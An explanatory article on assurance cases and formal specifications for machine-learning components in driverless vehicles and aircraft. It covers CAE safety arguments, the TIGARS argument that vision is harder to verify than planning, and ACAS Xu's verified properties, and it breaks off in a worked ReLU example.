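# Safety specifications for machine-learning components in assurance cases, and which properties of vision and planning models can be formally stated

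## Assurance cases and formal specifications

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated environment. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases, and UK regulation requires them for nuclear energy, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes. Developers of driverless vehicles adopted the method partly because they had no alternative. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues pointed out in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019) that machine-learning systems lacked validated standards, so a developer had to argue directly that the vehicle behaves as it should.

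A programmer writing conventional braking software works from a document that states what the software must do, and a reviewer can check the code against it. Neural networks largely lack such a document. Engineers instead collect examples and train the network until its outputs fit them. Anyone who wants to prove that the network behaves safely must therefore write a formal specification, a mathematically exact statement of which outputs or behaviours are acceptable under which conditions. Formal verification is a proof that a model of the system satisfies the specification for every input the specification covers. It is not obvious that people can write the specifications that matter. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, the report of the TIGARS project, held that vision models may be unverifiable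 against safety-relevant properties, while such properties can in principle be formulated for planning models.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation for writing assurance cases. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or one of its parts. Evidence is a factual record, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that justifies inferring a larger claim from evidence or smaller claims.

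A claim such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe on this route" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so the writer of the case breaks it down. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) restricts the writer to five kinds of step, called blocks, drawn from a study of real safety cases. Concretion gives part of a claim a more precise definition. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Calculation or proof derives the claim mathematically. Evidence incorporation attaches a record to a claim it directly supports. Each step also needs a side claim explaining why it is legitimate.

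The table shows one line of argument in the assurance case for a driverless vehicle, from the top claim down to a learned component, a network that finds stop signs in camera images. The figures of 95% and 80 metres come from a worked example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

| Block | Claim | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| (top claim) | The vehicle is acceptably safe on this route. | |
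| Concretion | On this route, the vehicle injures people no more often than a careful and competent human driver would. | This is the right meaning of "acceptably safe". |
| Decomposition, by hazard | The vehicle stops at stop signs at least as reliably as that driver. (Other claims cover pedestrians, junctions and so on.) | The list of hazards is complete. |
| Decomposition, by component | The detector reports stop signs early enough. (Other claims cover the planner and the brakes.) | If every part meets its claim, the vehicle stops. |
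| Concretion | The detector finds the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. | 95% and 80 metres are enough. |
| Substitution | The trained network does so on a test computer, with recorded images. | The test set-up is equivalent to the vehicle. |
| Calculation or proof | The hits and misses in the test imply a rate of at least 95%, at a stated confidence. | The images represent the route, and the statistics are sound. |
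| Evidence incorporation | The test report records those hits and misses. | The report is trustworthy. |

Most of the difficulty is in the right-hand column, as substitution shows. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same blocks to the claim that an AI model cannot help with cyberattacks, describes substitution as the step that turns "something measured" into "something useful". That step can be wrong even when the measurement is flawless. To catch such mistakes, writers using the 2021 templates of Bloomfield and colleagues record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to believe its opposite, and then answer them within the case.

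A proof about a neural network belongs in only one row of this table, the one for calculation or proof, where it can replace or supplement the count of hits and misses. It adds no evidence for the hazard list, the choice of 80 metres, or the equivalence of the test computer and the vehicle.

### Preconditions, postconditions and error rates

The simplest formal specification of a component has two halves. A precondition states which inputs it covers, and a postcondition states which outputs are acceptable for them. Write f for the component, P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition. The specification is then:

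for every input x: if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

A planner might receive two numbers, the vehicle's speed v and the distance d to a stationary obstacle ahead, and return a deceleration a. A vehicle that brakes steadily from speed v stops within distance d if its deceleration is at least v²/(2d). So the precondition could be that v is between 1 and 15 metres per second and d is between 20 and 100 metres, and the postcondition that a ≥ v²/(2d). At 10 metres per second and 25 metres from the obstacle, the planner must command a deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared.

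Infinitely many pairs of v and d satisfy that precondition, so testing cannot cover them all, but a proof can. The tools that Bloomfield and colleagues described in 2019 give a solver the specification, written as constraints, and a description of the network as a set of straight-line pieces. For this example, an engineer would first have to bound the curve v²/2d with straight lines. The solver looks for an input that satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition. If it finds one, the engineers have a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, they have a proof.

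An error rate is a different kind of claim:

the probability that Q(x, f(x)) fails, for an input x drawn from the distribution D, is at most ε.

This kind of requirement depends on D, the mix of inputs that the vehicle meets in use. In the stop-sign example, one such requirement is that the chance of the detector reporting a sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 299 independent frames without an error would be about 5%, so 299 clean frames support the claim at 95% confidence. The frames must be independent and drawn from D. Ten seconds of video of the same advertising hoarding contain about 300 frames, but these are so similar that together they provide only a little more information than one frame.

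By the same arithmetic, rare accidents require far more testing. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, a research institute in California, puts the fatal accident rate of human-driven cars in the United States at slightly more than 10 per billion miles and suggests 5 as a reasonable target for self-driving cars. To support that target at 95% confidence from driving alone, a fleet would have to cover about 600 million miles without a fatal accident, and after any change to the software, the earlier miles might no longer count as evidence.

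Neither kind of claim can replace the other. A proof does not cover inputs outside its precondition, however common they are, and a low error rate permits failures without identifying which inputs cause them. The two can be combined, however, and Rushby's account suggests that part of a proof's value is that it lets engineers infer more from failure-free operation. He relies on a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, who found the worst case for this kind of inference. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, from scrutiny of the design, that a system contains no faults, and then observe a number of uses without failure. They can be reasonably confident of about ten times that number of further failure-free uses. Without the prior confidence, they can barely expect the same number again.

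### From camera to motion

The stop-sign detector and the braking planner are different stages of the same processing chain. In the vehicle that Paterson and colleagues describe, a camera produces frames, and software cleans and resizes them (a high-definition frame holds about 6.2 million numbers before resizing). The detector is part of perception, which turns sensor data into estimates of the surroundings. It draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, for example as "car" or "stop sign". An object database combines detections from successive frames and other sensors to estimate where each object is and where it is going. A decision component, the planner, then chooses what to do and sends commands to the brakes, accelerator and steering.

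A component-level property, such as the braking rule, concerns the inputs and outputs of one link in this chain. In that rule, d is the distance the planner receives, and the rule does not require it to match the true distance, or ground truth. Suppose perception reports an obstacle at 25 metres when the true distance is 15. The planner commands a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, as its specification requires, but avoiding the obstacle takes 3.3 metres per second squared. If nothing corrects the estimate, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second, even though the proof about the planner remains valid. "The vehicle does not hit the obstacle" is a system-level property. The TIGARS report by Bloomfield and colleagues also classes safety as a system-level property, and warns that it may not be a relevant property of a component at all.

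In practice the estimate would probably change, because another frame arrives a fraction of a second later. The braking rule is an open-loop property: it concerns a single run of the planner and ignores the motion that follows. A closed-loop property concerns the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and moving, which can compensate for a problem or make it worse. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle covers another 5 metres at full speed, and a deceleration of 2 is no longer enough. But the planner then receives a distance of 20 metres and commands 2.5, which compensates for the delay. A small steering error, however, may grow, because it moves the vehicle and so changes the next image, which may produce a larger error.

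To prove a closed-loop property, engineers must model the network, the vehicle's motion, and how the sensors respond to the vehicle's new position. Such a property is closer to what safety requires, but proving it takes more assumptions. Testing involves a similar trade-off. The usual method is to run the complete vehicle through many scenarios and look for dangerous outcomes. Rushby objects that this confounds perception with action. He would start from a simulated world, feed its images to the perception software, and compare the resulting estimates with that world. This isolates the perception component but provides less information about what the vehicle would have done.

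### Meeting the specification and having the right one

Proving that a model satisfies its specification does not show that the specification captures what safety requires. People often confuse the two, and a successful proof makes this easier to do. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor reported a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing originally required a high g-force reading as well, but later dropped that condition, so a single faulty sensor could trigger the function in routine flight. This seems to have happened in two fatal crashes. Rushby, writing while the investigations were still open, concluded that as far as anyone knew the software "behaved correctly according to its requirements". A formal proof of the code against those requirements would presumably have succeeded.

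The most developed guidance on separating a model's compliance with its safety requirements from the validity of those requirements is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case. The requirements stage introduces two claims. The first is that the model satisfies its safety requirements, which developers support with tests, proofs or both. The second is that those requirements correctly capture what the wider system needs from the model. To support the second, AMLAS suggests expert review, or simulating a system that meets the requirements to check whether it is safe.

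Hawkins and colleagues attach two further obligations to formal verification. They require a documented justification that the formal property sufficiently represents the safety requirement in the intended operating environment. They also require evidence that the mathematical model used in the proof adequately represents the learned model, and that the proof's assumptions about the system and its environment hold. The guidance leaves open how to argue that last point. Rushby argues similarly from logic that formal verification shows one formal model to be consistent with another, and that the rest of the case has to connect both to reality.

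Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example shows how much can go wrong in translating a hazard into requirements on a detector. The hazard is that the vehicle runs a stop sign. They ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver, and how many signs a vehicle meets in that distance. These two figures give a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the planner's logic then determine how many frames need a correct detection, while speed and braking performance determine how early the detector must find the sign. In the resulting requirements, the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

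It is unclear from the wording whether the 95% is a total over all signs or applies to each sign separately. A detector that misses the same one sign in twenty in every frame would fail if the 95% applies to each sign, but it would pass if the 95% is a total, and the vehicle would drive through the junction at the missed sign.

The three requirements then become one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For a single type of object, this score is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports). If a detector finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms and never finds the other 10%, its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, where the curve ends, so the area is 0.90. This detector meets the requirement on the model but fails the original 95% requirement.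 Paterson and colleagues call for a justification that the threshold ensures all three requirements are met, but this example shows that a threshold of 0.90 could not be justified without extra conditions.

The position requirement has a similar problem. A predicted box must overlap the true box by a set proportion to count as correct. The article proposes to show that boxes with too little overlap also exceed the 1.2-metre limit. Safety requires the converse, that every box with enough overlap stays within the limit.

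Paterson and colleagues then add a proof about fog. An engineer writes a mathematical model that adds fog of strength ε to an image, and joins this model to the network. The tool DeepCert can then show that no fog below a certain ε changes the classification of any image in the verification set. In the article's illustrative plot, the detector stops meeting its requirement above 0.5. They argue that the detector is robust enough if fog on the real route never exceeds 0.5. The proof covers every fog strength below the bound, but only for the images in the set and under one formula for fog. The justification that AMLAS requires has to address whether that formula resembles fog on a road and what visibility corresponds to 0.5. Paterson and colleagues also concede that such proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

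More recent AI systems are even harder to assure this way. The York article mainly covers conventional models such as image classifiers and leaves out generative AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and listed formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside tests, expert judgement and operational data. They argue that the older style of safety case works less well for generative models because developers do not build them to a full behavioural specification. Developers discover what a model can do after training, and an outside supplier may update it without notice. A proof about the earlier version then does not support claims about the updated one.

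### Four tests of a specification

A specification can therefore be formal and still be of little use in an assurance case. Four tests help identify the useful ones. They are this reference's own synthesis, drawn mainly from the York guidance and the 2021 templates. In the templates, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss overlapping qualities, including that a requirement should be traceable, unambiguous, verifiable and feasible.

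1. The specification traces to a hazard. Someone can follow a written chain from a way in which people get hurt to the formula. The braking rule passes easily. Hawkins and colleagues give an example that struggles: a proof that a network's answer for one image survives any change of less than 0.06 in the pixel values reveals little about how the network copes with rain.

2. It has exact meaning. Every term in it refers to a variable with a defined range, so that two engineers given the same input and output must agree on whether the component complied. "Detect stop signs in good time" fails, and so does "95% of frames" until someone settles which frames.

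3. Engineers can check it on the real model. The network in the proof has to be the one in the vehicle, at its full size and in its current version. A result for a smaller stand-in needs a substitution step, with a side claim that is usually hard to defend.

4. It rests on assumptions that other evidence can support. The braking rule assumes that the reported distance is right, which no perception system can promise. Suppose instead that the error never exceeds 2 metres. The planner can allow for that by braking at v²/2(d − 2), which raises the required deceleration in the earlier example from 2 to about 2.2. Engineers can compare the camera's distances with those from a more accurate instrument and estimate how often the 2-metre bound fails. What they get from that comparison is an error rate, so the vehicle-level claim is again statistical, even though the proof about the planner covers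 every case.

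## The argument that vision cannot be verified and planning can

The TIGARS project examined what an assurance case for a driverless vehicle would need and which parts nobody could yet supply. The safety-engineering firm Adelard, City University of London, the universities of Nagoya and Kanagawa, and the company Witz ran the project and published their reports in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues outlined a CAE case for an experimental vehicle, from claims about the vehicle and its social setting down to claims about single learned components. They identified gaps where the case needed evidence that existing methods could not produce. One gap was at the component level, where methods for testing and verifying neural networks were too immature to support claims about how a learned component behaves.

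They recommended that researchers create safety specifications made for machine learning, and the mathematics to go with them, and that each specification contribute to an assurance case. The last condition matters because they could not find a safety claim that local robustness, the property most researchers were then proving, would support. In the same recommendation, they wrote that some algorithms, such as those for vision, "may be intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for the vehicle's safety, while other properties "can in principle be formulated" for systems such as planners.

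Both halves of the argument are hedged, and they make different kinds of claim. The half about vision concerns whether properties can be verified, while the half about planning concerns only whether they can be formulated, and an engineer can formulate a property that no tool ever proves. The wording also varies within the report. In one place, the properties that can be formulated for planners are "these properties" rather than "other properties". That would mean the same safety properties that may not be verifiable for vision can be formulated for planners, whereas "other properties" might have little to do with safety. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance based on their part of the TIGARS work, state the half about vision without a "may": specifications of perception systems are "not amenable to formalisation of constraints that can be proved".

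One part of the assurance case for a vision component, checking its code for ordinary software faults, needs no such specification. The TIGARS team ran Polyspace Bug Finder, a tool that examines source code without executing it, on YOLO, an open-source object detector that Witz and Nagoya had used in an early prototype of a golf buggy's speed controller. The tool reported memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. In a webcam demonstration, two processes could interfere with each other's use of the same image.

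The TIGARS case splits a learned component into a platform and an algorithm. The YOLO analysis concerns the platform, specifically the claim that the program runs the trained network correctly. The faults are evidence against that claim until someone repairs them. Even after the repairs, the program could correctly run a network that misses pedestrians.

TIGARS did not argue the claim about vision at length, but the wider literature contains four arguments for it, which concern different obstacles. Engineers may be unable to state a property, they may state it but be unable to prove that the network satisfies it, or they may prove it but be unable to validate it, meaning to show that the property and its assumptions match real driving conditions.

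### "Pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars. The standard assumes that someone can write complete safety requirements for every software component. They argue that the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" breaks this assumption because nobody knows the full set of conditions that make something a pedestrian.

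Salay and Czarnecki give a formula for the clear cases, in which an object is a pedestrian if it is standing up and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. The formula uses terms such as Leg(l) and Arm(a). To apply it to an image, a program has to determine which pixels form a leg, and nobody has defined a leg in terms of pixels. They call this the grounding problem. Each definition introduces more undefined terms without connecting them to the camera's pixel values.

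A missing specification affects more than proofs. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them, and calculated that the lack of a specification rules out about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods. This calculation assumes that engineers can read the model's inner workings, which they usually cannot do with a neural network.

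So engineers cannot state complete correctness as a condition on pixels. The argument leaves open whether they can state a narrower property, or define correctness in terms of something other than pixels.

### Realistic images have no mathematical description

A specification also needs a precondition, and the natural one for a camera network is "every image the vehicle could meet on the road". The high-definition frame in the stop-sign example holds about 6.2 million numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits, and nearly all of them look like noise. Nobody can write the inequalities that separate pictures of roads from noise. The size of the set alone would not prevent this, since the precondition of the braking rule covers infinitely many inputs with a few inequalities.

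Verification produces useless answers when a proof has to cover every possible pixel value. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the tool then always finds counterexamples, such as images without any texture, and that experts reject them as nothing like what a camera would see.

In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch approach the same problem through the operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work. They point out that describing a junction by its lanes, signs and traffic may be enough for planning, but perception also depends on lighting, colour and texture. The combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels, so the description of the domain has to stay coarse.

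Nobody can state the right precondition, so researchers usually settle for a substitute. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this substitute, which covers a small region around each training image. Engineers can state it exactly, and for some networks they can prove properties under it. But nobody has validated it, and a photograph taken tomorrow on the same road will normally fall outside all of the regions.

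### The model never receives the ground truth

A detector is right or wrong about the street, and all it receives is an image. Abrecht and colleagues make the underlying point that sensor measurements are only a proxy for the things engineers care about. The form of specification introduced earlier, Q(x, f(x)), has room for the image x and the answer f(x). "The reported distance is within 2 metres of the true distance" needs a third variable, the true state of the world s:

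for every state s, and every image x that the camera could take of s: the distance in f(x) is within 2 metres of the distance in s.

This statement is exact, so the argument shows only that engineers need an account of the images each state can produce in order to state correctness, not that they cannot state it. That account requires a model of the camera, the light, the weather and the surface of everything in view, and such a model is very hard to validate.

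A specification for a vision model may also be impossible to satisfy. To a single camera, a child 10 metres away can look the same as a double-height picture of the child 20 metres away. If the two images are identical, the network estimates the same distance for both, and the estimate is wrong by at least 5 metres for at least one of them. So no network, however it is trained, can satisfy the 2-metre specification if its precondition includes both scenes.

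### Large networks are hard to analyse

The methods that the TIGARS team reviewed had handled small networks. One from 2010 handled fewer than a dozen hidden neurons, and one from 2016 handled six layers and hundreds of neurons. The camera networks that Cheng and colleagues discuss can contain millions of neurons. Proving a property is NP-complete even for simple networks, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Tools have improved since the TIGARS reports. Cordeiro and colleagues count more than a dozen verifiers, and developers have entered them in an annual competition since 2020.

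This argument concerns whether a property can be proved, not whether it can be specified. It applies equally to large planners and large detectors, and better tools or smaller networks would weaken it. A less obvious problem with proofs also affects both kinds of model. Most tools reason about exact real numbers, but the network in the vehicle rounds every result, and researchers have found inputs for which the rounded network violates a property that a tool had proved.

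### Specifying part of the task

Salay and Czarnecki rewrite the requirement in ISO 26262 so that engineers must still produce the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements on the data. A partial specification is a necessary condition for correctness, but some incorrect detectors also satisfy it. For example, the classification must not change when a pedestrian appears further to the left in the image, or when it snows. Engineers can use such conditions to choose training data, prove properties of the trained network, or check its outputs on the road.

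How much a partial specification helps depends on the claim. The condition that anything the detector reports as a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall rules out some false alarms, but most safety claims about pedestrians concern the ones the detector misses. A detector that never reported anybody would satisfy this condition and the one about moving to the left. A condition against misses would have to require the detector to report a pedestrian whenever the scene contains a standing figure with legs, arms, a torso and a head, which again raises the problem of defining a leg. Partial specifications can therefore support claims that a detector is free of particular faults, but the claim that it finds people still rests on tests.

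Engineers can sometimes avoid defining "pedestrian" by having the vehicle stop for every obstacle, since every pedestrian is one. The vehicle will then also stop for some harmless obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki think that "detect obstacles within 10 meters" is completely specifiable, and that conventional software using radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can meet it. They concede that the vehicle would still need to tell pedestrians from other obstacles if it had to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

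### Stating the property over the world

A more ambitious reply takes the property out of the image altogether. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2018, agree that a formal specification of human-like perception is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. They argue that engineers can specify the vehicle instead. For an emergency braking system they write:

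G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ]

The formula is written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, in which G means "at all times". It means that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance from any object around it must exceed a minimum Δ. The formula refers to positions, not pixels or pedestrians, so the grounding problem does not arise.

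This is a system-level property, and engineers still need one for the network. For that, Seshia and colleagues propose to describe each scene by a list of meaningful features, s, such as which road users are present and where they are. A rendering procedure R turns the list into an image. They can then require that similar scenes receive similar answers:

for all scenes s and s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

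The change answers two of the arguments. An engineer can write a precondition as ranges, for example pedestrians between 5 and 50 metres away, and s supplies the ground truth that the image lacks. Engineers must still validate R, because a proof of this kind covers only the images that R can produce. The assurance case therefore needs a side claim that a real camera would produce similar images. Seshia and colleagues say that describing the features and the rendering still needs much work.

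They also describe the step from the braking formula to a requirement on the network as unfinished. Their earlier work derived limits on the network's inputs from the requirement on the vehicle, but these limits only indicated where to search for counterexamples and did not specify the network. Perception contracts, a later attempt to provide such a specification, define how the estimated state must relate to the true state.

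### Trained definitions and specification languages

Cheng and colleagues addressed the grounding problem by training a second network to supply the definition. They worked on an Audi network that takes camera images and computes the next point for the vehicle to steer towards. Among other properties, they wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels, but people can label images that show it, so the team trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier takes its inputs from one of the last layers of the Audi network, so the proof only had to cover the layers after that one.

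They also assumed that the values in that layer stay within the range produced by the training images, which came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. A runtime monitor has to check this while the vehicle drives. Under these assumptions they proved the property, but they could not prove the more useful one, that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends to the right. The classifier did little better than chance at detecting other road users in adjacent lanes, probably because the Audi network had discarded that information before its last layers.

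The proof assumes that the classifier is never wrong. If it can fail to recognise a bend, Cheng and colleagues weaken the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that an image shows a bend to the right and the classifier misses it. Engineers have to estimate γ from data, so the proof now depends on an estimated error rate in place of the missing definition. The classifier's mistakes may also coincide with the dangerous cases. If the Audi network represents a sharp bend internally as a straight road, the classifier works from the same faulty values and misses the bend, so the proof does not cover that case.

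*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) generalises the approach with specification networks, which are trained to represent concepts that have no formal definition. Regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply these networks as a common reference. That would make the definitions public and stable, but a proof would still show only that one trained network agrees with another.

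Cordeiro and colleagues treat the missing description of realistic images partly as a fault in specification languages. The standard language, VNN-LIB, cannot refer to a data set, so an engineer has to generate separate text for each image instead of writing "for every image in this collection". A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let the engineer write the property once and attach the data.

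Vehicle also addresses what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. A planner's specification may give speed in metres per second, while the network receives speed rescaled to between 0 and 1. To prove a property of the whole program, engineers have to prove a property of the network, then show that it implies the intended property once the conversions are included, and finally show that the intended property implies the property of the program.

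These languages remove a source of mistakes, but engineers still have to work out what to specify. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already called for a high-level specification language, and it named the lack of specifications for systems that learn from data as the main obstacle. Seven years later, engineers have better languages, but most would still use them to describe small regions around training images.

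### Why planning looks easier

The braking planner from the previous section has two inputs, a speed in metres per second and a distance in metres. An engineer can set the range of each input from the vehicle's top speed and the reach of its sensors. If a tool returns the counterexample "12 metres per second, 30 metres", anyone can see that this could happen on a road, but nobody can say the same of an image without texture.

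The required output comes from physics, so engineers can derive the braking rule, v²/(2d), without collecting examples of good braking.

A planning network can often also be compared with a conventional version of the same system. TIGARS pointed out that Reluplex, then the most notable verification tool, was demonstrated mainly on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that its designers had already built as a conventional table. Bloomfield and colleagues expected that the tool could verify some planners too. They added that such methods suit only systems specified well enough that someone could have programmed them conventionally.

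If a task can be formally specified, there may seem to be no reason to train a network for it. Salay and Czarnecki's version of ISO 26262 requires engineers to use ordinary software whenever it can implement a safety requirement acceptably. But a planner's specification can be partial and still rule out the dangerous outputs. The braking rule sets a minimum deceleration, and many decelerations satisfy it. Training can determine which of them is comfortable for passengers, while the proof concerns only the minimum. A planner's unsafe outputs are often much easier to describe than its best one, whereas describing a pedestrian detector's unsafe outputs already requires knowing where the pedestrians are.

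The same rule is useful even if the planner is too large to verify. TIGARS recommended runtime monitors for components that are hard to assure, provided that engineers can find a region of behaviour that is safe, useful, and easier to describe than the component. A monitor could calculate v²/(2d) and apply the brakes whenever the planner commands less deceleration than that.

Some planning is more complicated than this. Engineers know the dynamics of their own vehicle but can only make assumptions about what other people will do. Taken literally, the formula of Seshia and colleagues is violated whenever another driver swerves into the gap, however well the vehicle behaves. A single network that maps camera images to steering commands has no separate planner to specify, so all the difficulties with pixels apply to it.

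### What a proof about a planner presupposes

Part of the contrast between vision and planning comes from where engineers draw the boundary between the two components. A planner's specification can use the words "obstacle" and "pedestrian" because the planner receives them as labels in its input, and producing correct labels is the perception component's task.

The braking rule can allow for some errors in that input, such as a 2-metre error in distance, but not for a missing object. Suppose the planner receives a list of nearby road users, and engineers prove that it acts safely for every possible list. The proof also covers a list that omits a pedestrian who is actually there, and for that list driving on is the correct answer. No safety margin in the planner's specification helps, because the specification has no variable for someone whom perception did not report.

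Labels can also be wrong in ways that no one anticipated. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets, so a detector would generally label their riders as pedestrians. Suppose engineers had proved a planner safe on the assumption that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. A pedestrian 4 metres from the vehicle's path would then need at least 2 seconds to reach it. A scooter rider moving at 6 metres per second would need two-thirds of a second. The proof would still be valid, but it would not cover the mislabelled rider, who is moving faster than it assumes.

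## ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network with written safety properties

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It receives the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and recommends turns to its own aircraft, the ownship. It acts as a planner because it takes physical quantities as input and outputs a manoeuvre. Researchers have written exact safety properties for a neural version of it and proved several of them, so it is the best-known example of what the TIGARS team thought possible for planners.

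The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts, and stored the results in a lookup table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that this table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

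The table has seven inputs, and each network receives five of them:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The other two inputs are the previous advisory and τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. The engineers chose nine values of τ and trained one network for each combination of τ and the five possible previous advisories, 45 in total. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and outputs a score for each of the five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

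### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 is:

for every ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int: if

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200,

then y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

Here y_COC is the score for clear of conflict, and the other four are the scores for the turns. The angles are in radians, and the upper limits on ψ and the speeds come from the input range the engineers built the networks for. The property requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet (460 to 550 metres) away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the ownship, and both aircraft are fast. Every term is a number that the network receives or returns, so the property avoids the difficulties of defining a pedestrian in pixels.

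The table gives all ten properties and the results of 2017.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | Proved for 1 of 36 networks, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close, ahead and approaching | Some turn | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
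| 4 | Intruder close, ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship | Some turn | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 network |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Proved for 1 network |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer for 1 network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | False for 1 network |
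| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 network |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Proved for 1 network |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already shown, so the engineers planned to retrain it. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 failures of property 2, however, was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was wrong, at least as written. An assurance case would need to record who decided this and why, so that a reviewer can tell a corrected requirement from one weakened to fit the network.

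Even a property this short can be misstated. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds how often random inputs violate property 2, but describes the property as requiring that clear of conflict is never the best advisory. Under the original scoring, that would forbid the network from letting the ownship carry on when a slow intruder is more than 10 miles away.

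Properties 1 and 2 also assume that the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second (about 680 knots) or faster. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published standards for the system cover ground speeds only up to 600 knots. The two properties date from an early prototype, and in a safety case for the standardised system they would not apply to any permitted flight.

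### How a proof about a ReLU network works

Each hidden neuron in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is positive, the neuron outputs it and is called active. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero and is called inactive. For any fixed combination of active and inactive neurons, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, so a proof can treat each combination separately.

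Take a network with one input, x, between 0 and 4, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 3 − x).

The score for clear of conflict is y = h₁ + h₂, and the score for turning is always 1.5. The property is that the network always advises a turn, so y must be above 1.5 for every x between 0 and 4. To prove it, a solver looks for a violation, an x for which y is 1.5 or less. There are four combinations to check:

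| h₁ | h₂ | Possible x | y | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
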